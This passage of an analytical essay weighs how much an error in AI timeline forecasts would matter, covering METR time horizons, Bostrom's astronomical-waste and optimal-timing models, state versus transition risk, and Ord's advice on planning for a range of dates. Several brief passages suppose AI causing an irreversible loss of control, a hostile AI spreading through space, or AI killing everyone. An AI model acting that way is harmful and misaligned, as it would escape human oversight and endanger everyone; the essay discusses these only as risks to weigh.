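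The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. That implies about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median must be later. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

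A poll from October 2026 gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when a system would perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent replied that such a system already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and another 19 per cent in three to five years. Together these groups make up 66 per cent of the researchers, while 4 per cent thought such a system impossible. The sample is small, and the definition covers a wide range of tasks, while the AI Impacts definition covers all of them.

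More than half of the same researchers, 52 per cent, thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66 and 52 add up to 118, at least 18 per cent of them must have given both answers. Some presumably expect the breakthrough soon. For superintelligence, the share who thought one necessary rises to about 70 per cent, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

Ord lists fourteen mistakes people make when thinking about such dates. They include forecasting different events with the same words, quoting a central date without its range, treating the year something could happen as the year it will, and assuming that all abilities will arrive together. Most of the mistakes that affect the date itself would make it too early. He still thinks governments pay too little attention to early dates, and he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

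### From the length of a task to a date

Many of the earlier dates rely at least partly on METR's time horizons. METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took.

In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its present tasks are that long. If the true horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested the model, it would have to double about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long. The table assumes a doubling either every four months, close to METR's estimate for the years since 2023, or every 207 days, close to its estimate for the whole period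 since 2019.

| Horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (170 hours) | 3.4 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7 | 2.3 years | 4 years |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 3.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 130 working years | 14 | 4.7 years | 7.9 years |

AI would reach a horizon of one working year in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 per cent would add little delay. If the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth as long as the 50 per cent horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, which is nine months at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower.

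The last row comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. It estimates when AI will become an "automated coder", able to do all the coding in AI research. This is a milestone on the way to an intelligence explosion and much less than a singularity. The modellers first work out how the time horizon would grow with effective compute if only people did the research. They extend that relationship to the time horizon required for an automated coder, which gives the effective compute needed. They then estimate what share of coding AI can do at each lower level of effective compute, and how much this speeds up further progress.

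One of the modellers' estimates put the required length at about 130 years, which readers questioned and the group defended as "maybe reasonable". In the table's simple extrapolation, requiring 130 working years instead of one adds 2.3 years at the faster rate and four at the slower. The group's sensitivity analysis found that some inputs affect the date of the milestone and the speed of later progress much more than others, and the public version has a slider for each of the five most influential. The group also wanted to set the threshold in other ways, such as with Cotra's biological anchors, but ran out of time. Alexander says even this group has low confidence in its account of how fast AI will improve itself.

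Under this method, plausible changes to the rate and threshold move the date by years, but the error could be larger if the trend breaks. Suppose the horizon doubles three more times in a year, to 128 hours, and then only once every five years. The four further doublings needed to reach a working year would take twenty years instead of sixteen months. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report as saying that by 2030 progress could stop near its present level, slow down, continue steadily or accelerate sharply.

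The date could also be wrong by decades if the test tasks do not represent real work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Ord points out that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI, or how many abilities AI will still lack once it has mastered today's tests. Even a superintelligent system might begin like a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. He estimates that it might need six months to twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job, because some experience can only be gained over calendar time.

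In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on material closer to ordinary jobs. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's answers from experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Improvement was gradual and spread across many kinds of work, with few sudden jumps in any one kind. If this trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates on most text-based tasks to reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, counting answers that are just good enough as successes.

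This makes it less likely that progress is confined to artificial tests. But the required reliability could matter more here than in METR's data. The success rate rose from 60 to 70 per cent in fifteen months, so the odds of success grew from 1.5 to 2.3. If the odds keep growing at that rate, success will reach 90 per cent in about four years but will take more than ten to reach 99 per cent, in 2036. The study also leaves out physical work and any task that a language model could not attempt in text.

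AI may also be able to do a job years before it is used to do it. Alexander gives only a 50 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of them. Someone who judged his median of 2034 by looking at employment in 2040 might wrongly conclude that he had missed.

### How wrong a date can still be

A forecast of 2045 can now be at most 19 years too late, because the predicted event has not happened yet, but it can be too early by any number of years. Each year without the event lowers that 19-year maximum by one. Good's forecast can no longer be too late, because its date has passed.

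As the calculation with Cotra's model showed, an error in the growth rate also costs more years when progress is slower than expected. If the expected wait is W years and progress runs at a fraction s of the expected speed, measured in orders of magnitude a year, the wait becomes W/s. For the forecast to be fifty years too early,

s = W / (W + 50).

| Forecast date | Most it can be too late | Speed that makes it 50 years too early |
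|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 years | 7% of the expected speed |
| 2038 | 12 years | 19% |
| 2045 | 19 years | 28% |
| 2098 | 72 years | 59% |

A forecast of 2030 can be off by fifty years only if progress nearly stops, for example because of a missing idea or a lasting ban, while a moderate error in the growth rate is enough to put a forecast of 2098 off by that much. A near date is therefore fairly insensitive to small errors in the rate, but it depends heavily on the assumption that nothing important is missing.

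The singularity may also never happen, in which case a forecast can't be off by any particular number of years. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, estimated the chance of a singularity within a hundred years by multiplying the probabilities that human-level computers would be built, that they would then rapidly improve themselves, and that this would make the world unrecognisable. He thought a reasonable person could put the first two anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent and the third between 20 and 90. The product ranges from 0.2 to 73 per cent, and he considered about 1 to 50 per cent a more moderate range. Anyone whose estimate is below 50 per cent has no median date before 2111, however early they think the singularity would come if it came at all.

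## Would a fifty-year error matter to the very long run?

If a forecaster predicts that superintelligent AI will arrive in 2045 and it arrives in 2095, the error affects the distant future only through what happens during the fifty extra years. Those years could change the chance that humanity has a future that may last a billion years, and even a very small change in that chance matters more than a fifty-year delay. The writer George Dvorsky gave timing less weight. Debating the novelist Ramez Naam in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he said that "timelines don't really matter", whether the wait is decades or centuries, because the real concern is whether the technology is feasible.

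### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), begins with an argument for haste. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for a century, a fifty-year delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 5 × 10²² fewer lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 5 × 10³⁷ lives by his figures.

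Yet Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, would cost every future year instead of fifty. Let P be the probability that humanity reaches this future, v the value of each year of it, L the number of years for which the resources last, and D the delay. The expected value is then

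P × v × (L − D).

A delay removes the fraction D/L, which for fifty years is five parts in a hundred million if L is a billion years. Increasing P by one per cent of its value is then worth about as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. So Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

The value v doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe. The ratio of the two losses is the same for 10²³ people in space as for ten billion on Earth, so doubts about space travel matter here only if they are a reason to expect a shorter future.

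The lost lives still matter on this view. If two dates carried exactly the same risk, Bostrom's reasoning would favour the earlier one. It also relies on the premises that future lives count as much as present ones, that more time and resources allow more value, and that the future is very long.

### An unusual period, whatever the date

Holden Karnofsky gives a reason to care little about the exact date that does not depend on how we value future lives. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that if the world economy kept growing by 2 per cent a year, after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so every atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

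Karnofsky therefore expects the present pattern to end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion of growth that soon runs into limits. The economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Robin Hanson's earlier version of the argument, which assumed that the economy doubles every 15 years. At that rate, it would reach the equivalent of one present-day world economy per atom in about 3,500 years.

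Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more material. Karnofsky responds in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. His original essay grants that a future civilisation might support several economies the size of today's world economy on one atom, but only after changing more radically than people have in all of history. If so, the present way of life is temporary whether or not such growth is possible.

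On this reasoning, growth can continue at its present rate for only about 82 more centuries, so this is probably one of the eighty or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. Moving the singularity from 2045 to 2145 is a delay of only one century out of those 82, so it barely affects that conclusion. However, the argument doesn't show that AI will end the present pattern, or that people alive now will decide how it ends. Growth could also fade gradually over two thousand years.

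### Fifty more years of danger

Bostrom's ratio counts a delay only as lost time, but during that time people would also face dangers from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and future inventions. Suppose these dangers carry an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a figure chosen for illustration, and that superintelligent AI would end them. The chance of surviving fifty years is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1 per cent, so the delay adds a risk of about 4.9 per cent. If the future could last a billion years, that risk is as bad as losing 49 million years, which is about a million times worse than losing fifty.

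A far smaller risk would also outweigh the lost time. If the future would last L years and each year of delay carries a small probability h of losing it, a fifty-year delay loses, on average, about 50h of the future to the risk and 50/L to the delay itself. The risk is the larger loss whenever h exceeds 1/L, which is one in a billion per year if the future would last a billion years.

Nobody knows the true yearly risk. A comment on *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov* warns that compounding a single rate, while ignoring uncertainty about it, overestimates how fast risk accumulates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 per cent, so the average is still 0.1 per cent. The risk over fifty years is then 4.8 per cent, almost the same as before. Over a thousand years it is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at a constant 0.1 per cent, so the warning matters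 much more for long delays.

The calculation also assumes that AI removes the other dangers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom writes that superintelligence might prevent threats such as nuclear war and synthetic biology, but that this may depend on whether one power controls it or several compete. If these dangers continue after superintelligence arrives, an earlier date gives less protection.

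### Risks of waiting and risks of change

Whether a delay helps depends on a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from staying in a situation, so it grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving to a new situation. Superintelligent AI is the standard example, because the main danger comes when people build it, however long they have waited.

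If s is the transition risk after a delay of D years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

(1 − h)ᴰ × (1 − s).

Waiting lowers the first factor but may raise the second. The table shows the result for a fifty-year delay, assuming a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year and transition risks chosen for illustration.

| Transition risk without delay | Transition risk after 50 years | Survival without delay | Survival with delay |
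|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 80% | 71% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 76% |
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 86% |
| 2% | 0% | 98% | 95% |

When the transition risk starts at 20 per cent, the delay helps if it brings the risk below about 16 per cent. When it starts at 2 per cent, waiting adds more risk than even a perfectly safe transition would remove.

The best delay may be somewhere between zero and fifty years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of preparation reduces the transition risk by more than the danger that year adds. If the transition risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every ten years, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 38 years, when the remaining risk is 1.4 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. It also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing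 to take larger gambles.

Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad for the long run, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book. He judged the state risks before AI, which add up the longer we wait, to be low compared with the risk of the transition to AI. The summary includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a civilisation that spread among them, so some step towards spreading that far must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something probably stops civilisations like ours. A hostile AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers, so the obstacle is more likely to be a danger that comes before AI. Reaching AI sooner would shorten our exposure to that danger.

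This is weak evidence that we should hurry. The hard step could just as well be the origin of life, which has already happened, and an AI could destroy its makers without ever spreading through space.

### The speed of the change

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that stagnation is dangerous once a risky technology exists. Growth can help people find technical protections sooner, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. The paper finds that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

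Their result for transition risk is less favourable to speed. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they write that bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged unless the risk rises more than in proportion to their pace. Suppose humanity has to get through an amount X of risky research at speed u, which takes X/u years. If the yearly transition risk is cu, where c is a constant, the total is

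cu × X/u = cX,

whatever the speed. If the yearly risk is cu², the total is cXu, so going twice as fast doubles it. A state risk of h a year adds hX/u. For small risks, the sum of the two is

X × (h/u + cu),

which is smallest when u = √(h/c). A higher state risk makes the safest speed faster. As long as there is any state risk, the safest speed is above zero.

These results support faster growth more than they support an early singularity. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration that affects every sector equally. If only AI were delayed by fifty years, medicine, safety research and the economy could continue to advance, but so could biological weapons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could come soon, spending several years developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous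 ones could be quite valuable.

### What people could do with the time

How much a delay reduces the transition risk depends on when it happens. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of control. A laboratory that first devoted all its computing power to safety research, then followed the original development path no more than twelve months late, could reduce the risk to 8 per cent. In the model, computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's wait the laboratory could repeat its capability research with one eighth of its computers instead of half, and most of the rest could continue working on safety.

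These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan emphasises that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces such a risk. If safety research achieves little, slowing down mainly adds months of exposure to dangerous systems that already exist. But the example shows why an extra year late in development could be worth more than several decades earlier on. Safety researchers in 1975 would have had little to test, and Bostrom points out that researchers may be able to invent some controls only once the rest of the system is highly developed.

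Early decades could still be valuable for other reasons, and Bostrom mentions better institutions, better coordination, and improvements in human intelligence. He finds the effect on politics harder to judge, because it depends on social and geopolitical changes that nobody can predict well. A fifty-year delay would have moved superintelligence from 1895 to the end of the Second World War, or from 1945 to the calmer 1990s. People's values could likewise become more or less humane over the next fifty years.

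The date also affects who builds superintelligence first. A country that is ahead in 2030 might be behind in 2080. If the first group to build it can make its own power or values permanent, the effect of who came first could last as long as civilisation does. Bostrom notes that a developer with a long lead has time to pause for a safety test, but may also find it easier to keep the benefits for a small group.

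The lead depends in turn on how suddenly progress speeds up. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, if progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays roughly a year behind. If progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to reach that point could gain the equivalent of many years. A late singularity could be more abrupt than an early one if a large hardware overhang had built up by then, and small projects might also have enough money to take part.

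What makes AGI arrive earlier or later may matter as much as the date itself. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that choose between speed and safety. In their model, giving each company more resources always makes the expected arrival earlier, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on which side of a cutoff the companies are on. Two worlds that reach AGI in the same year could therefore face different risks.

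Nobody can be confident about the direction of all these effects, but they would have to cancel almost perfectly for the date not to matter. If a fifty-year shift changed the chance of a good long future by only one in a million, that change would matter twenty times as much as the fifty years themselves.

### How much depends on the premises

The premise about time discounting makes the largest difference. If someone discounts future benefits at a rate of d a year, delaying the entire future by D years divides its present value by (1 + d)ᴰ, however large that future is. The first row of the table assumes a billion-year future. The other rows assume a future long enough that when it ends hardly affects its present value.

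| Yearly discount rate | Value lost in a 50-year delay | Delay that a 1% higher chance of reaching the future would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000005% | 10 million years |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 10 years |
| 1% | 39% | 1 year |
| 3% | 77% | 4 months |

Bostrom writes that delay can still be an enormous loss even if future value is discounted somewhat. He is right, because a small fraction of an astronomical value is still astronomical. But a discount rate of only 0.1 per cent a year reduces the delay worth accepting for a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk from ten million years to ten.

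There are good reasons not to discount people's well-being in this way. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Economists often discount money because people will probably be richer later and need it less, but that doesn't make a later person's suffering less important. They may also discount because the future might never arrive, but Bostrom's formula already includes that risk in P, so discounting for it would count it twice.

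Another premise is that more resources allow more value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who must weigh faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer, the planner should accept very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If it loses value more slowly, the planner should accept much more risk, and how much depends more on the growth rate under AI. Doubting that wealth keeps adding value is therefore a reason to favor safety over speed.

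The future might also be much shorter than a billion years. If it lasts 10,000, a fifty-year delay removes half a per cent of it, and a one per cent higher chance of reaching it justifies a delay of only about a century. If existential risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, with the singularity bringing no lasting safety, the expected future would be about 1,000 years. Bostrom's ratio holds only if the yearly risk falls almost to zero at some point. People who think humanity is living through what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "time of perils" expect it to do so.

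Someone who doubts this can still reach nearly the same conclusion. Suppose the future has a 99 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion. Its expected length is then about 10 million years, and fifty years is five millionths of that. Someone who won't let an unlikely but enormous future dominate a decision can reject this average, and would then give the fifty years more weight.

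Finally, Bostrom's argument is easiest to state in total utilitarianism, in which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being. Many philosophers reject that theory because it can rank a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes. Bostrom replies that the argument also works for someone who values relationships, character or achievement, as long as they don't think good lives count for less when many others exist. Even a theory based on average well-being across history can give a similar answer. If future people would live much better than past ones, extinction would keep the average low, while fifty more years of ordinary lives would hardly change it.

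On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who exist either way. The conclusion is much less secure on this view, because fifty years can be most of a lifetime for those people.

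## Would it matter to people now alive, and to what they should do?

Someone born in 2026 will be 19 in 2045 and 69 in 2095, while someone who is 30 in 2026 would be 49 and 99. If superintelligent AI cures ageing, a fifty-year delay could mean that most of today's adults die before they can benefit. If it kills everyone, the same delay would let most of them live out their lives. The date therefore matters far more on a person-affecting view than in Bostrom's long-run argument. For present decisions, the size of the error matters less than whether a plan has time to produce results before the singularity.

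### Three billion deaths

About 63 million people died in 2025, or 173,000 a day, according to United Nations figures republished by Statistics Times (2025). At that rate, 3.2 billion people would die in fifty years. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect yearly deaths to keep rising as the world's population ages, so the true number would probably be higher. If yearly deaths rose in a straight line to the 123 million the UN projects for 2100, about 4.2 billion people would die in the fifty years after 2025.

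Some of the people who would die during a fifty-year delay have not been born yet, and many person-affecting views leave such people out. But most are alive today, and they make up about half of the present population. Even a very capable AI would not save everyone, since new treatments take time to reach people and some would still die in accidents. The number of deaths over those fifty years is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many the delay could cause.

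### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them at once, but refusing it isn't safe either.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Let x be the probability that it goes badly. Launching now then increases life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

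(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI only raised the remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, it would fall to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

In the same model, Bostrom's constant death rate gives people 40 more years on average, so 71 per cent of those now alive would die during a fifty-year delay. Even if fifty years of research made the launch perfectly safe, people now alive would do better with an immediate launch unless it carried more than a 69 per cent risk of killing them all. If half of them survived the wait, as the UN figures suggest, that threshold would be a little under 50 per cent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 24 per cent with Bostrom's death rate.

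### How long to wait

Bostrom also calculates the best length of wait, supposing that safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ the risk afterwards (1/1,400). If the launch would be catastrophic with probability p₀ today, the probability after t years is

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt),

where r measures the speed of safety progress. A person's expected remaining years are then

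E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest when the remaining risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The rule for when to stop waiting is the same as in the long-run calculation, except that the harm from waiting another year is now that year's ordinary deaths. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

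| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is fast, a short wait is enough. If it is very slow, waiting longer reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. A long delay makes sense when the initial risk is high and research makes steady but modest progress.

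Bostrom's constant death rate exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. If everyone had a 1 in 40 risk of dying each year, about 550,000 people would die every day, more than three times the real number. The real average across the whole population is about 0.8 per cent a year, because most people are young enough to have a low risk. With that figure and a 10 per cent yearly fall in the danger, waiting stops being worthwhile when the danger reaches about 6 or 7 per cent, rather than 19 per cent. If the danger starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is then around ten years instead of eight months, which is still much shorter than fifty years.

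The best delay also depends on other assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is 29 years with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and zero without discounting. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, so Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. The best delays are then somewhat longer in most cases.

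Bostrom also models a pause after AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system. In one scenario, developers need five years to reach AGI, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and more slowly afterwards. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best plan in the model is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. If developers could skip the first five years, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

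He also warns that a badly timed pause could do harm. People who pause long before there is anything dangerous to test may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again later. A forecast that is decades too early could therefore leave them without a pause when they need one. He says his models do not, by themselves, support any particular policy.

### Whose interests count

Some people alive today have more to gain from an early launch than others. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low risk of death that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so that person loses almost nothing by waiting another year. If research reduces the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, the same formula implies that someone with a 6 per cent chance of dying this year should stop waiting once that risk falls to about 36 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally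 prefer an earlier date. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society becomes earlier too.

Better medicine could reverse much of this. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, without help from AGI. Bostrom calculates that waiting fifty years would then cause no more deaths than waiting less than ten does now. A fifty-year error would matter far less to people alive today, since most of them could expect to see the later date. One reader complained that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is fair, because progress against ageing without superintelligence would weaken the main argument for haste.

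A more basic objection is that people care about more than how long and how well they live. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic points out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children is a reason to prefer later dates, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to prefer earlier ones. He agrees that he has left out the wish for humanity to continue. He examines the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics and does not endorse it as a complete theory.

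Another critic tests the argument on earlier generations. On the model's numbers, a 4 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth more than a certain 40 years. By that reasoning, a medieval ruler should have used an elixir that had a 4 per cent chance of working and would otherwise kill everyone on Earth. Almost certainly, nobody would then be alive today. Most people would call that choice monstrous, which suggests that they do give some weight to people who come later.

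It is less clear how much weight people give to future generations. Another participant cites falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. The critic answers that governments plan for centuries when they store nuclear waste. Either way, a person-affecting calculation can't settle the question alone, and anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations has a reason to accept a longer wait for more safety.

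The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Some readers worry more about a future in which a few powerful people use obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. If that is a serious possibility, the acceptable risk is lower than Bostrom's thresholds suggest.

Häggström, who is 58, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls such a position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he turns 65. Under the simplest model, someone with 25 years left should prefer an immediate launch to none, even at a 98 per cent risk of death. Someone in that position who still objects must doubt that a successful launch would give them 1,400 years of life, expect that waiting would make the launch safer, or care about more than their own lifespan. All three are reasonable, and the first two depend on facts that nobody yet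 knows.

### Planning for a range of dates

No one controls the date to the degree that Bostrom's model assumes. Most people can only decide what to do without knowing the date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that they should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing an early or a late one. He gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, though his median is 2038.

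Ord illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have arrived by then. Ord breaks the forecast down by American presidential term.

| Period | Chance that the AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Present term, to January 2029 | 28% |
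| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the likeliest term would be preparing for the wrong one about two times in three.

Ord warns against two common mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He imagines a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. Experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but that doesn't justify acting as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the event, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

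He recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, since the world would be least prepared for it. But he also wants some people to prepare for late arrival. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry, much higher unemployment and a public that feels very differently about AI. A plan that relies on the people who now run a particular company or government may be useless by then.

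A late singularity would also give slow projects time to succeed. Ord's examples are founding a research field, building an organisation, completing a doctorate and rising through a large institution. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. After 17 years it has more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that together they have thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

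A new book takes about five years to have much influence. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI makes it useless before then, its expected value falls by only 20 per cent, so writing it may still be the best choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

He also thinks people should avoid naming a single year in public, because most people take it as the date after which they can call the forecast wrong. If 2027 passes uneventfully, he expects some of them to dismiss warnings about AI altogether.

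### Whether to concentrate on early dates

The main objection in the discussion of Ord's essay comes from a reader who accepts the wide range of dates but thinks most people should still concentrate on early ones. This reader gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. The reader argues that an early arrival would be more dangerous, so preparing for it could prevent more harm. It is also easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Such preparation usually remains useful if the date turns out to be late, whereas work designed for a late date tends to help less if the date is early.

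The same reader is not convinced by the counterargument he finds most persuasive, which is that work to improve the long-run future, beyond ensuring that humanity survives, may achieve more when there is plenty of time. New institutions or moral ideas, for instance, may need decades to gain support.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a project for early dates is worth 1 if AI comes early and 0.8 if it comes late, while a project for late dates is worth 0.3 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. The early project is better if the chance of early arrival exceeds 22 per cent. If the late project can achieve twice as much in both cases, the early project is better only if that chance exceeds 75 per cent. Someone whose estimate lies between 22 and 75 per cent could improve their decision more by finding out how well each project would do if AI came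 at the other time than by refining the forecast.

The advice also depends on what other people are doing. Ord thinks the world as a whole prepares too little for early dates, while AI safety specialists may already focus on them too much. Another reader disagrees about the specialists and thinks too few of them are trying to delay the date, even though research is less likely to solve the problem in time if there is less time left.

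### When the date changes the best choice

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two projects. It can pay experienced researchers to produce safety methods within a year, or fund a ten-year programme that trains new researchers. The immediate project is worth 1. The programme is worth 3 if the students finish before transformative AI arrives and nothing if they don't.

| Transformative AI arrives | Immediate project | Training programme |
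|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 0 |
| 2045 | 1 | 3 |
| 2095 | 1 | 3 |

An error of fifteen years can matter more to this foundation than one of fifty, because moving the date from 2030 to 2045 reverses its best choice, while moving it from 2045 to 2095 leaves that choice the same.

Since the foundation doesn't know the date, it should compare expected values. The programme is the better choice if the chance of having more than ten years is above one in three. On Kokotajlo's forecast that chance is about 24 per cent, so the programme is worth about 0.7 and the immediate project is better. Ord gives no figure for ten years, but interpolating linearly between his one-in-five chance of arrival within five years and his median of 2038 gives a 55 to 60 per cent chance of having more than ten. The programme is then worth about 1.7. If the foundation could divide its money, it might fund both, particularly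 if the first grants to either project achieve more than the last.

The date makes no difference to some other decisions. Suppose a government considers requiring AI companies to report serious accidents. The system would cost $10 million a year and save $20 million a year by preventing repeated accidents with AI that people already use. The government would gain $10 million a year whether the singularity comes in 2030, in 2095 or never. The date affects its total gain but not whether it should set up the system.

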